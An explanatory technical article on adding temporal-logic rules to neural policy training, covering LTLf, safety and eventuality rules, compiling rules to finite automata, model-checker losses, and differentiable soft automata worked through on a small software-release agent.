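# Training neural policies to obey safety and ordering rules: automaton-based losses and model-checker losses

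## Temporal rules, automata and model checkers

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions or generates the next item of a sequence. The agent might be a robot or a program that releases software. Engineers usually train a policy to do a task well by having it imitate recorded behaviour or collect reward. They often also want it to obey rules, many of which concern time, such as "never delete the backup", "pass the tests before deploying" and "eventually answer every request". One way to teach such a rule is to write it in a formal language and add a term to the training objective that measures how badly the policy breaks it.

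Researchers build that term in two main ways. They can translate the rule into a finite automaton, a small abstract machine, and run it on the policy's behaviour. Or they can give the rule, along with a mathematical model of the policy and its surroundings, to a model checker, a program that computes whether the rule holds across everything the model allows, or with what probability. Both methods draw on formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove that systems meet their specifications, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

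### Policies, traces and losses

At each step, a policy takes in the current situation, or the sequence so far, and picks an action, usually by assigning a probability to each one. To apply a rule to a run of the policy, an engineer first labels every step with a symbol that keeps only what matters for the rule. The finite sequence of symbols is the trace of that run. For example, a step in which a release agent types forty lines of commands may become the single symbol "tests passed". Labelling errors can go unnoticed, because a method that works on traces cannot penalise a deletion that the labels miss.

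Training works by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse. The task loss measures performance on the job itself. For policies that generate sequences it is typically the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gave a low probability to the item that actually came next in the recorded data. Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating, for each adjustable number (weight) in the network, how the loss would respond to a tiny change in it, and then shifting all the weights slightly in the direction that helps. It does this many thousands of times. A rule enters through a second number, the logic loss, and a common recipe blends the two:

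total loss = w × logic loss + (1 − w) × task loss

The logic weight w ranges from 0, where the rule has no effect on training, to 1, where the task has no effect.

Gradient descent can't learn from a verdict of "obeyed" or "broken" because the verdict's gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change to one weight almost never changes the symbols the policy produces, so the verdict stays the same. Much of the work in this field consists of finding a replacement for the verdict that changes when the weights do.

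A rule about order adds another difficulty, because no single step contains enough information to judge it. Deploying is correct if the tests passed ten steps ago and a violation if they did not, but the action looks the same in both cases. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that must eventually reach a goal while always avoiding hazards. Judging this agent requires the whole trace, because it fails if it touches a hazard before reaching the goal or if it stays safe but never gets there.

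### Writing a rule down

Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Standard LTL describes infinite traces, which suits systems that should never stop, such as servers and operating systems. Policies mostly run in episodes that end, so work on training them tends to use the finite-trace version, LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi examined LTLf in detail in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. A formula combines symbols with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four temporal operators. In the examples below, t stands for "tests passed", d for "deploy" and x for "delete backup".

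| Operator | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step of the trace | G ¬x: the agent never deletes the backup |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step of the trace | F d: the agent deploys at some point |
| X p (next) | there is a next step, and p holds at it | X t: the tests pass at the next step |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬d U t: the tests pass at some point, with no deployment before it |

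Some temporal formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. At the last step, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. G F p means that p keeps recurring forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it means only that p holds at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. This is because F p can be true at the last step only if p holds there. Anyone who copies a formula from a textbook on infinite traces may therefore be training on a different rule from the one intended. The formula G(a → F b), "whenever a happens, b happens then or later", keeps a useful meaning on finite traces.

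### Rules that fail at a moment, and rules that can wait

Verification researchers classify temporal rules by how a run can break them. Alpern and Schneider gave the standard definitions in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A rule is a safety rule if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. A rule is a liveness rule if every partial run has some continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every rule is the conjunction of a safety rule and a liveness rule.

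The everyday meanings of "safety" and "liveness" don't reliably show how to classify a rule. In *Classifying Properties*, Naumovich and Clarke (2000) compare two requirements on a program. "The program must create a communication socket" is a liveness rule, while "The program must create a socket before any disk access" is a safety rule, even though creating the socket seems equally a "good thing" in both.

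The same reasoning covers "A before B" in general. For example, a run breaks the rule "no deployment (d) before the tests pass (t)" at the first d with no earlier t. Nothing the agent does afterwards can undo that, so this is a safety rule. An example of "every A is later followed by B" is G(t → F d), which requires a deployment at some point after each time the tests pass. The traces t d and t d t d satisfy this rule, while t and t d t do not. The agent can always repair an unfinished trace by adding another d, so this rule, unlike the first, cannot fail before the run is over.

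The formula ¬d U t is too strict for the first rule. The until operator, U, requires t to happen eventually, so an agent that neither tests nor deploys would violate the formula. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a rule that is part safety and part liveness. The pure safety version needs the weak until, W, which also accepts traces where neither t nor d ever happens. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference list of common rules and their formulas, gives "S precedes P" as ¬P W S.

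As De Giacomo and Vardi remark, the term "liveness" fits finite traces badly. It often refers to the properties that no finite run can settle, but the end of a finite trace settles whether a required event happened. "Eventuality rule" is a better name for a rule that something must happen before the trace ends. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four verdicts for traces still in progress: temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated and permanently violated. An eventuality rule is temporarily violated until its event happens, while a safety rule is permanently violated once broken.

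### A release agent

A software-release agent will serve as a small example for comparing methods. At each step it produces one symbol: t (tests passed), d (deploy), x (delete backup) or o (anything else). It must never produce x, must not produce d before t, and must eventually produce d. The first two requirements are safety rules and the last is an eventuality rule.

| Trace so far | Verdict if the run stopped here | Could later steps change the verdict? |
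|---|---|---|
| t o o | broken: no deployment | yes, a d repairs it |
| o t d | obeyed | yes, an x would break it |
| o d | broken: deployed before any test passed | no |
| t d x | broken: deleted the backup | no |

Permanent satisfaction never occurs in this task, because an x can always come next. The choice between the two kinds of until also makes no difference. The agent has to deploy and cannot do so before the tests pass, so the tests have to pass under either kind.

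The rule may also be weaker than an engineer wants. The trace t d o d obeys it, although no test passed between the two deployments. A policy could therefore follow the rule perfectly without running the tests a second time.

### Automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states. For each state and symbol, there is exactly one next state. The automaton reads a trace one symbol at a time, moving to the next state after each symbol, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state.

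An automaton for "never x" needs only two states, clean and spoiled. It starts in clean, which is accepting. The symbols t, d and o keep it there, while x moves it to spoiled, where it stays whatever symbol follows. Spoiled is a failing state, meaning that no path leads from it to an accepting state, so the trace has broken the rule for good. An automaton for "eventually d" also has two states, waiting and done, but no failing state, because d can always still occur. The trace can therefore be judged only at its end, which is why Ansarifard and colleagues close each trace with a special end-of-trace symbol.

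Automata suit rules about order because the current state sums up everything in the past that matters, so a d that can't be judged on its own is easy to judge once the state is known. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, and existing software does the translation automatically. Some DFAs, however, have no equivalent LTLf formula. For instance, a DFA can accept exactly the traces of even length, which De Giacomo and Vardi list among the properties that LTLf cannot express.

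### One run or all runs

A trace checker is a program that decides whether a single trace satisfies a rule. Given a DFA for the rule, the checker is almost trivial to write, since each symbol requires only one table lookup. Trace checkers belong to the field of runtime verification. Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that this field studies executions as a system produces them, and can do so without a model of the system.

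A model checker takes a formal model of the whole system as input. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) describes the checker's job as exhaustively checking whether all the model's possible behaviours satisfy the property. If some behaviour does not, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that shows how the violation occurs.

Sampling many traces and checking each one can still miss rare violations. If a release agent deletes the backup in one run out of a thousand, a tester who samples a thousand independent runs has about a 37% chance of seeing no deletion. Checking every possible trace is impractical, since four symbols and twenty steps give about 1.1 trillion traces. Model checkers avoid listing traces by working on the states of the system, which many runs share.

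When the environment involves chance, the model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Fixing the policy removes the open choice between actions and leaves a purely probabilistic system, called the induced Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker such as Storm can then compute the probability that the rule holds, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation would only estimate it.

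A safety guarantee for a policy that always takes its most probable action may not hold if the deployed policy samples its actions instead. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a policy on a simplified version of the climbing game *Crazy Climber* and computed the probability that the player ever collides with an object. The probability was 0 when the policy always took its most probable action and 1 when it sampled actions according to its own probabilities, presumably because small chances of a bad move add up over an unlimited climb.

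All of this requires a model. Gross and Spieker's method needs discrete states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. The result applies to the model, which may differ from reality. Bollig notes that a model can include executions that never occur in practice, so a verdict over all of them is misleading. Omitting something real from the model is more dangerous, because the checker can then approve a policy that later fails.

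### Three things called a "model-checker loss"

People use "model-checker loss" loosely, for three procedures that need quite different things.

Some papers use "model-checker loss" to mean a loss from evaluating a formula on a trace. The policy produces a run, and a smooth version of the formula maps that run to a number with a gradient. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) computes a loss from LTLf formulas this way. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys robot policies that learned from demonstrations with temporal formulas as extra loss terms. Evaluating the formula doesn't use a model of the system, so this is differentiable trace checking, and calling it model checking overstates what it does.

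Others mean a probability computed on a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on adjustable parameters, which can represent a policy. The training signal is the gradient of the probability that the rule holds. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (2021) applies gradient descent to the probability of reaching a set of target states. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses such gradients to adjust an already trained policy towards satisfying an obligation.

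The remaining usage refers to a verdict or counterexample fed back into training. The model checker runs as an ordinary program with no gradient passing through it, and something else uses its output to change the policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a large language model writes a small network's weights directly and edits them when the model checker, Storm, reports a violation. In one run, a round of edits aimed at matching a dataset of optimal actions raised the agreement to 98.4% but broke the safety requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, the policy met the requirement again. This is a "loss" only in a loose sense, since there is no gradient descent, but the checker's output does shape the policy. *COOL-MC* (2022), by contrast, can verify a policy at any stage of training but does not change the training.

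Strictly speaking, only the computed probability and the fed-back verdict involve model checking, because only they cover runs the policy has not yet produced.

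## From a written rule to a finite automaton

Every automaton-based method begins by compiling the rule into a DFA, once, before training starts. For the release agent, the rule is

G ¬x ∧ (¬d U t) ∧ F d

or in words: never delete the backup (x), don't deploy (d) before the tests pass (t), and deploy at some point. Very little of the past matters here. An observer only needs to know whether the tests have passed, whether a proper deployment has followed, and whether the agent has already done something it can't undo. Four states can hold all of that.

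| State | t | d | x | o | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untested (start) | tested | failing | failing | untested | no |
| tested | tested | deployed | failing | tested | no |
| deployed | deployed | deployed | failing | deployed | yes |
| failing | failing | failing | failing | failing | no |

The trace o t d o takes the automaton through untested, tested, deployed and deployed, so the automaton accepts it. The trace t o o ends in tested, which isn't an accepting state, so the automaton rejects it. The trace o d t d reaches failing at its second symbol and stays there, so the automaton rejects it too, even though it would accept the last two symbols, t d, on their own.

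### Splitting a formula into now and next

Translation software gets to such a table by splitting each temporal operator into a condition on the current step and a condition on the rest of the trace:

- p U q is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))
- F p is equivalent to p ∨ X(F p)
- G p is equivalent to p ∧ N(G p)

N, the "weak next" operator, differs from X only at the last step of a trace, where N p is always true. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these laws to build a deterministic automaton directly. When a symbol arrives, every condition on the current step becomes true or false, leaving a formula about the rest of the trace. Researchers call this rewriting *formula progression*.

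If the first symbol is t, G ¬x stays the same, ¬d U t becomes true and can be removed, and F d remains because no deployment has happened yet. That leaves G ¬x ∧ F d. If the first symbol is o, the whole formula stays the same. A first symbol of d makes ¬d U t false, and a first symbol of x makes G ¬x false, so either one makes the conjunction false. From G ¬x ∧ F d, reading d leaves only G ¬x, and after that only x changes the formula.

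The rewriting therefore produces only four formulas: the original, G ¬x ∧ F d, G ¬x, and "false". These are the DFA states untested, tested, deployed and failing, in that order. Each state describes what the agent still has to do or avoid.

The two kinds of "next" determine which states accept. F d carries over to the following step through X, which requires that step to exist, so a run that stops in the tested state is not accepted. G ¬x carries over through N, which doesn't require a following step, so a run can stop in the deployed state. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) writes this difference into the formulas themselves. Its rules add "and the trace does not end here" to whatever X carries over, and "or the trace ends here" to whatever N carries over.

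According to *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), repeated rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer. Simplifying after each step usually prevents this, though some pathological formulas still grow exponentially. Even when the formula gets longer, its smallest DFA is never larger than the DFA for the original, as De Giacomo and colleagues prove. But the software must detect when two long formulas are equivalent, or it will create duplicate states.

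### How large the automaton gets

The classical translation first turns the rule into a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), then turns the NFA into a deterministic one (DFA). An NFA may have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a trace if any path through it ends in an accepting state. *Better Algorithms for Analyzing and Enacting Declarative Workflow Languages Using LTL* (Westergaard, 2011) describes the first step. Each NFA state is a set of obligations, and an "or" splits a state into two copies, one for each way of satisfying it. The second step tracks all the paths at once, so each DFA state stands for a set of NFA states.

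Geatti, Montali and Rivkin (2024) explain in *Foundations of Reactive Synthesis for Declarative Process Specifications* that translating a formula to an NFA and converting that NFA to a DFA can each cause exponential growth. A formula of size n can need about 2ⁿ NFA states. Each DFA state is a set of NFA states, so the DFA can have up to about 2^(2ⁿ) states. Ignoring constants, n = 5 gives a bound of 4.3 billion DFA states.

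De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues call the doubly exponential case rare. Xiao and colleagues call DFA construction the main bottleneck, in theory and practice, of LTLf synthesis, the problem of deriving a correct program from a formula. They could both be right, since synthesis researchers look for hard formulas. In one benchmark from *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, an agent maintains a binary counter and receives up to 30 goals in sequence. Given an hour on a laptop, the better of two programs handled 25 goals for a six-bit counter, 19 for an eight-bit one and none for a nine-bit one. Part of that hour goes to solving a game played on the automaton, so DFA construction may not be the only cause of these limits.

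*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025), which trains networks to predict how a business process will continue, uses ltlf2DFA to translate formulas into automata. Another translator, Lydia, breaks the formula into its parts and uses an older program, MONA, to combine and shrink the automata.

Rules can be combined by running their automata side by side. The release rule has three parts, whose DFAs have two states (never x), three (no d before t) and two (eventually d). That makes 12 combinations, of which a trace can reach only eight. From five of those eight, no continuation can satisfy the rule. Minimisation merges states that accept exactly the same continuations, so these five become one, which gives the four-state table above.

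### The rules of business processes

Much of the experimental work uses Declare, a language for business processes. An analyst picks rules from a fixed catalogue of templates, such as "a happens at some point" or "every a is later followed by b". Mezini and colleagues, citing Westergaard, write that Declare formulas are known to give DFAs of polynomial size.

That holds for a single rule, because the catalogue is fixed and software can prepare an automaton for each template in advance, then rename the symbols. The claim is too strong for a specification, which is a conjunction of many rules. If ten rules each require a different event to happen at some point, the DFA needs a state for each combination of events that have happened, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. By Westergaard's own analysis, most of the algorithms for whole specifications are exponential in the worst case. The one linear-time algorithm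 produces a nondeterministic automaton for the negated specification, which is less useful. Geatti and colleagues give a better general result, that a Declare specification has a DFA of at most singly exponential size. They translate each template into an equivalent formula about the past. Such a formula depends only on events that have already happened, so the automaton doesn't need nondeterminism, and this removes one of the two exponentials.

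Westergaard made the translation 1,000 to 10,000 times faster on randomly generated specifications by translating the rules one by one and then combining the results. This raised the manageable size from around 5–10 tasks and constraints to around 50.

Real specifications also seem to produce much smaller automata than the worst case. Mezini and colleagues mined rules from three real process logs. Seven rules gave a DFA with 6 states, 39 rules gave 10 states, and 56 rules gave 13. Presumably rules mined from one process overlap so much that most add nothing new for the automaton to track. The largest automaton has 676 transitions, which is 13 states times 52 symbols (51 activities and an end marker). Mezini and colleagues take this number as a sign of complex rules, but it mostly reflects the size of the vocabulary.

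### Symbols the rule ignores

A DFA straight from the translator isn't ready for training, partly because it may only have transitions for the symbols in the formula. The release rule, for example, doesn't contain o, but the agent produces it all the time. Mezini and colleagues add a self-loop at every state for each symbol missing from the formula, so that reading one doesn't change the state.

This is correct for the release rule but not for every rule. For example, G(t → X d) means "whenever the tests pass, deploy at the very next step", so the trace t o d violates it. But an automaton with a self-loop for o skips the o, reads t d, and accepts. A self-loop also fails for G t, which any o should violate. The safe procedure is to treat an unmentioned symbol as a step at which every symbol in the formula is false, and to follow the DFA's transition for that case. For many rules, that transition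 is a self-loop.

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and an automaton with a transition for each would be unwieldy. Mezini and colleagues suggest mapping all the irrelevant tokens to a single catch-all symbol, like the o used for the release agent.

### Marking the end

The DFA also needs transitions for the end-of-trace symbol. Mezini and colleagues add two states for it, success and failure. The end symbol leads from any accepting state to success and from any other state to failure. The automaton never leaves either new state once it enters, and success becomes the only accepting state. In the release agent's table, the "Accepting?" column becomes a fifth column of transitions, with "yes" replaced by success and "no" by failure. Failure then behaves exactly like the existing failing state, so the two can be merged, leaving five states.

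One consequence is that a run that never ends counts as a violation. Mezini and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "every a is later followed by b" and three sampled traces, each cut off after four symbols. The trace a c b followed by the end symbol passes. The trace a a followed by the end symbol fails, even though a b comes afterwards. The trace a b b b has satisfied the rule since its first b, but it also fails because it hasn't ended. The estimated acceptance probability is therefore one third. Ansarifard and colleagues adopt the same convention. A low acceptance probability can thus mean either that the policy breaks the rule or just that it is slow to finish.

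The convention also has to be the same everywhere. Ansarifard and colleagues use one shared end symbol for the data set, the mapping to symbols, the automaton and the loss, in order to rule out mismatches. Without that, several things can go wrong with the release agent:

- The recorded episodes just stop, with no end symbol. The flawless trace t d then never reaches success. The logic loss pushes the policy to produce an end symbol, while the task loss, which has never seen one in the data, pushes it not to.
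- The data contain an end marker, but the labelling code files it under "anything else". The automaton reads t d o, stays in deployed, and again never reaches success.
- The automaton ignores the end marker, and the loss looks at the state after the last position. Sequence models often keep generating after the end. The output t o, end, d then finishes in deployed, and the loss rewards a run in which the agent stopped without deploying.

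Which formula is right can depend on when an episode ends. In the grid world that Ansarifard and colleagues use, an agent has to reach a goal and avoid bombs. They point out that G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal) can be shortened there to ¬bomb U goal, because an episode stops at the goal. If the agent kept moving after reaching the goal, the shorter formula would accept a run in which it later stepped on a bomb.

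### Finding the failing states

Some losses penalise a policy for stepping into a failing state, so the software needs a list of failing states. To find them, it marks the accepting states and searches backwards, marking every state with a transition into a marked state until nothing changes. The states left unmarked are failing. For the release agent, the search starts at success and marks deployed (through the end symbol), tested (through d) and untested (through t), but never reaches failing.

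Once the end symbol is added, even a pure eventuality rule such as F d has a failing state, though only the end symbol leads to it. The policy can then learn not to stop before d occurs, but the failing state gives it no signal against any other action.

For large specifications, Mezini and colleagues suggest keeping a separate small automaton for each rule and accepting a trace if all of them accept. This avoids the large combined DFA but can delay detection of a violation. Suppose the release agent must eventually deploy, and a second rule forbids deployment after a code freeze, f. After the trace t f, neither automaton is in a failing state, because the first can still accept if a d follows and the second can still accept if none does. But no continuation satisfies both rules. A single DFA for both rules is in a failing state at this point, and *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) gives this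 early detection as the reason for building one.

### Rules that contradict each other

If the code freeze were in force from the start, the specification would contain both G ¬d and F d, and no trace could satisfy it. The DFA would accept no traces, so the acceptance probability would be zero whatever the network's weights, and the logic loss would be constant and have no gradient. Mezini and colleagues note that their system still learns in this case, but only from the task loss.

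This failure is easy to miss because training looks normal. The task loss falls and the policy gets better at its job, but the rules have no influence. Losses of this kind usually take a logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is infinite, so an implementation without a safeguard may crash and reveal the problem. Checking for it directly takes almost no computation. If the start state is on the list of failing states, the rules contradict each other. Westergaard mentions that the automaton can also be used to find events that can never occur in a valid run and rules that the others already imply.

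Checking the DFA cannot reveal that a logically consistent rule is impossible to follow in the environment, because the DFA contains no information about the environment. For example, a rule might require a deployment to a server that rejects every deployment.

### From raw data to symbols

The automaton also doesn't define what t, d and x look like in the data. This hardly matters in a business log, because each entry already names an activity. But a robot or a game-playing agent produces positions, velocities or images, and somebody has to decide which of them count as "bomb". Ansarifard and colleagues use a hand-written function for each environment that takes the raw data of one step and returns K yes-or-no answers. Nobody can write such a function by hand for camera images, so a second network has to classify each frame.

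In general, LTLf lets any combination of the K symbols hold at one step, so the DFA has 2ᴷ possible inputs. Declare and the release agent's table assume exactly one event per step. Suppose an engineer drops that assumption, and the agent runs a script that both tests and deploys. The formula ¬d U t only forbids deployment at steps before the first t, so a step labelled with both symbols takes the automaton straight from untested to deployed. The automaton accepts this even if the script deployed before testing.

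The policy may also not output the data needed to compute the labels. Ansarifard and colleagues train a Trajectory Transformer, which predicts whole trajectories, including the states the agent will pass through, so the symbols can come from its own output. They also train a Decision Transformer, which predicts only actions. Because the rule is about where the agent ends up, they had to train an additional network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The automaton then reads predicted positions, so if the prediction puts the agent one cell to the side of a bomb it would have hit, the logic loss counts the step as safe.

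## Running an automaton on probabilities instead of symbols

A DFA reads one definite symbol per step, but a policy produces probabilities. A program therefore has to pick a symbol, such as the most probable one. The gradient disappears at that point, as it does with a bare verdict. If training raises the probability of t (tests passed) from .60 to .61, the program still picks t and the DFA still moves from untested to tested.

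A soft automaton follows every symbol at once, weighted by its probability, instead of choosing one. It tracks the probability that the DFA is in each state and outputs the probability of acceptance. A small change in the policy changes this output slightly.

### A DFA written as matrices

For each symbol j, write a square matrix T_j with one row per current state and one column per next state. Put a 1 where the DFA goes and a 0 everywhere else. Each row then contains exactly one 1. With the states in the order untested, tested, deployed, failing, the matrix for d is:

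```
        0  0  0  1     untested → failing
T_d  =  0  0  1  0     tested   → deployed
        0  0  1  0     deployed → deployed
        0  0  0  1     failing  → failing
```

A row vector holds the current state. The start state, untested, is (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by T_d gives (0, 0, 0, 1), the failing state. Running a DFA on a trace is therefore a chain of matrix multiplications.

The multiplication also works if the vector holds probabilities. If the DFA is in untested with probability .1, tested with .6 and failing with .3, then reading d turns (.1, .6, 0, .3) into (0, 0, .6, .4). When the symbol is uncertain too, the soft automaton computes the result for every symbol and weights each by the symbol's probability:

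q_k = Σ_j p_k(j) · q_(k−1) T_j

Here q_k is the vector of state probabilities after step k, and p_k(j) is the probability of symbol j at that step. After the last step n, the acceptance probability is the dot product q_n · f, where f is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. The calculation uses only additions and multiplications, so standard software can differentiate it. *DeepDFA* (2026) uses this update, and *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) applies the same idea to policies trained in differentiable simulators.

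The calculation also takes little compute. For a run of twenty steps, the soft automaton combines four states with four symbols twenty times, instead of going through 1.1 trillion traces. It can merge all traces that lead to the same state because the DFA treats them identically from then on.

### Two steps of the release agent

Suppose the policy gives these probabilities, and the run stops after two steps (the example leaves out the end-of-trace symbol):

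| | t (tests passed) | d (deploy) | x (delete backup) | o (anything else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | .6 | .2 | .1 | .1 |
| Step 2 | .1 | .7 | .1 | .1 |

The automaton starts in untested, where t leads to tested, o leaves the state unchanged, and both d and x lead to failing. After the first step, the state probabilities are .1 for untested, .6 for tested, 0 for deployed and .2 + .1 = .3 for failing.

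For the second step, the four matrices can be blended into one, Σ_j p_2(j) T_j:

| From | to untested | to tested | to deployed | to failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untested | .1 | .1 | 0 | .8 |
| tested | 0 | .2 | .7 | .1 |
| deployed | 0 | 0 | .9 | .1 |
| failing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying (.1, .6, 0, .3) by this matrix gives the final probabilities:

- untested: .1 × .1 = .01
- tested: .1 × .1 + .6 × .2 = .13
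- deployed: .6 × .7 = .42
- failing: .1 × .8 + .6 × .1 + .3 = .44

Deployed is the only accepting state, so the acceptance probability is .42. The usual logic loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln .42, or about .87. The loss would be zero if the policy were certain to obey the rule.

### What the gradient rewards

The effect of one symbol at one step on the acceptance probability is a sum over the states the DFA might be in. Each term is the probability of being in that state multiplied by the probability of acceptance from the state the symbol leads to.

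At step 1, the DFA is in `untested` with probability 1. The symbol `t` moves it to `tested`, where its chance of acceptance is .7, the probability of `d` at step 2. The gradient for `t` is therefore 1 × .7 = .7. At step 2, `d` leads to acceptance only if the DFA is in `tested`, which has probability .6, so the gradient for `d` is .6 × 1 = .6. Every other gradient is zero. The gradient for `t` at step 1 is positive, even though testing alone doesn't satisfy the rule, because the policy is likely to deploy next.

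The other three symbols at step 1 all have a gradient of zero. Choosing d or x breaks the rule permanently, while choosing o leaves only one step, which isn't enough to test and deploy. If the run had a third step with the same probabilities as step 2, the gradient for an initial o would be .1 × .7 = .07, while those for d and x would stay at zero. The soft automaton therefore needs no extra component to distinguish delays from violations.

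A network usually computes a raw score for each symbol and passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. For the loss −ln P, where P is the acceptance probability, the gradient with respect to a score is the symbol's current probability minus its share among accepted traces. The only accepted trace of length two is "t d", so t has a share of 1 at step 1, and its gradient is .6 − 1 = −.4. The gradients for d, x and o are .2, .1 and .1. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the score for t and lowers the others. The logic loss here equals the cross-entropy loss for imitating "t d". On longer runs, where many traces satisfy the rule, the target is a weighted mixture of them.

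### When the acceptance probability is exact

Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024) prove in *NeSyA* that the final vector gives exactly the total probability of the accepted traces if the choices at different steps are independent, so that a trace's probability is the product of its per-step probabilities.

This is often reasonable for a network that labels images one at a time, since misreading the second image has no effect on how the network reads the third. It is much less reasonable for a policy, which usually acts in light of what it has already done. Take three policies that each run for two steps and, averaged over many runs, produce t half the time and d half the time at both steps:

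| Policy | True chance of obeying the rule | Soft automaton's answer |
|---|---|---|
| does "t d" or "d t", with equal chance | .50 | .25 |
| does "t t" or "d d", with equal chance | 0 | .25 |
| tosses a new coin at each step | .25 | .25 |

The soft automaton receives the same input in all three cases, so it must produce the same output, which is correct only for the coin-tosser. The error in the second row is more worrying for safety, because a policy that never obeys the rule gets a quarter of the credit.

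The error can also distort training. Suppose a policy always obeys the rule, doing "t d o" half the time and "o t d" the other half. Its average probabilities also allow combinations that it never produces, such as "o d o", so the soft automaton returns .5 and the logic loss is .69. Gradient descent can reduce this loss only by making the policy less varied, such as by settling on one of the two traces.

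van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied this effect for logical losses in general. In their example, a network looks at a traffic light and reports one probability for red and another for green, and a rule forbids both at once. If the network treats the two lights as independent, the chance of obeying the rule is 1 − p(red) × p(green). This reaches 1 only when one of the two probabilities is zero. The network therefore has to become certain that red is off or that green is off, even if the image gives no evidence for either. They prove that the same thing happens for every rule. An independent model minimises the loss only if it fixes some of its variables, and those fixed values must be enough to guarantee the rule by themselves. They also show that the solutions are often disconnected from one another, which makes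 the loss hard to optimise.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that networks settle on one valid answer because researchers apply these methods improperly, not because of independence. Even if they are right about why this happens, .25 is still the wrong answer for a policy that obeys the rule half the time. One way to avoid the problem is to sample whole traces from the policy and run the automaton on those, as Ansarifard and colleagues do.

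### When several symbols hold at once

The update above assumes exactly one symbol per step. But a camera image may show both that a driver is tired and that the road is blocked. Manginas and colleagues designed NeSyA for such cases. It labels transitions with logical formulas instead of single symbols, and the network gives each basic statement its own probability.

The running example is the rule "if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car should not be going fast at the next step". Suppose the network gives "tired" a probability of .8, "blocked" .3 and "fast" .6. One transition requires that the car is not going fast and that the driver is tired or the road is blocked. Three combinations satisfy it. The car is not going fast in any of them, and either only the driver is tired (.224), only the road is blocked (.024), or both are true (.096). These probabilities add up to .344,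 which becomes one entry of the transition matrix, and the rest of the calculation proceeds as before. Researchers call this summing of combinations *weighted model counting*.

The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, so NeSyA compiles each formula beforehand into a small circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit gives the same sum without listing the combinations. Compiling a complicated formula can take a lot of computation, but NeSyA does it only once.

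DeepStochLog and DeepProbLog, which are more general than NeSyA, compute the same acceptance probability far more slowly. On the hardest of three test patterns, with sequences of 30 images, NeSyA took 0.08 seconds per batch update and DeepStochLog took about 30 seconds. On the simplest pattern, with a single sequence of 15 images, NeSyA took 0.02 seconds and DeepProbLog took 140 seconds.

In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco instead give each possible combination its own symbol. Nine statements would normally need 2⁹ = 512 symbols, but only 32 of these make sense in their video experiment, because a person can't walk and run at the same time.

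NeSyA also treats the statements within one step as independent, which is wrong when they exclude each other. If the release agent gives t a probability of .6 and d a probability of .2, NeSyA would assign .6 × .2 = .12 to both happening at once, even where the labelling never allows it. A softmax over single symbols assigns no probability to two symbols occurring together, so it suits a business log better. NeSyA's formulas are better suited to a scene with many separate features.

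### Fuzzy and weighted automata

An earlier version of the idea uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. *Grounding LTLf specifications in images* (Umili, Capobianco and DeGiacomo, 2022) computes "a and b" as a × b and "a or b" as a + b − a × b. The second formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. But the ways of reaching a DFA state are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should be added, with no overlap to subtract.

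In the release example, the fuzzy value of deployed is still .42, because only one route leads there in two steps. The value of failing, which can be reached by several routes, drops from .44 to about .37. The four values now add up to .93 instead of 1, and the shortfall can grow with each step. The result is a usable training signal, but it is not the probability that the policy obeys the rule.

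*Deep Weighted Finite Automata* (Casone and Peñaloza, 2026) starts from weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers, and takes those numbers from a classifier's confidence in each symbol. With ordinary addition and multiplication, the update is the same as DeepDFA's. In the paper's worked example, the rule is "every a is followed immediately by b", and two uncertain observations give an acceptance probability of .87.

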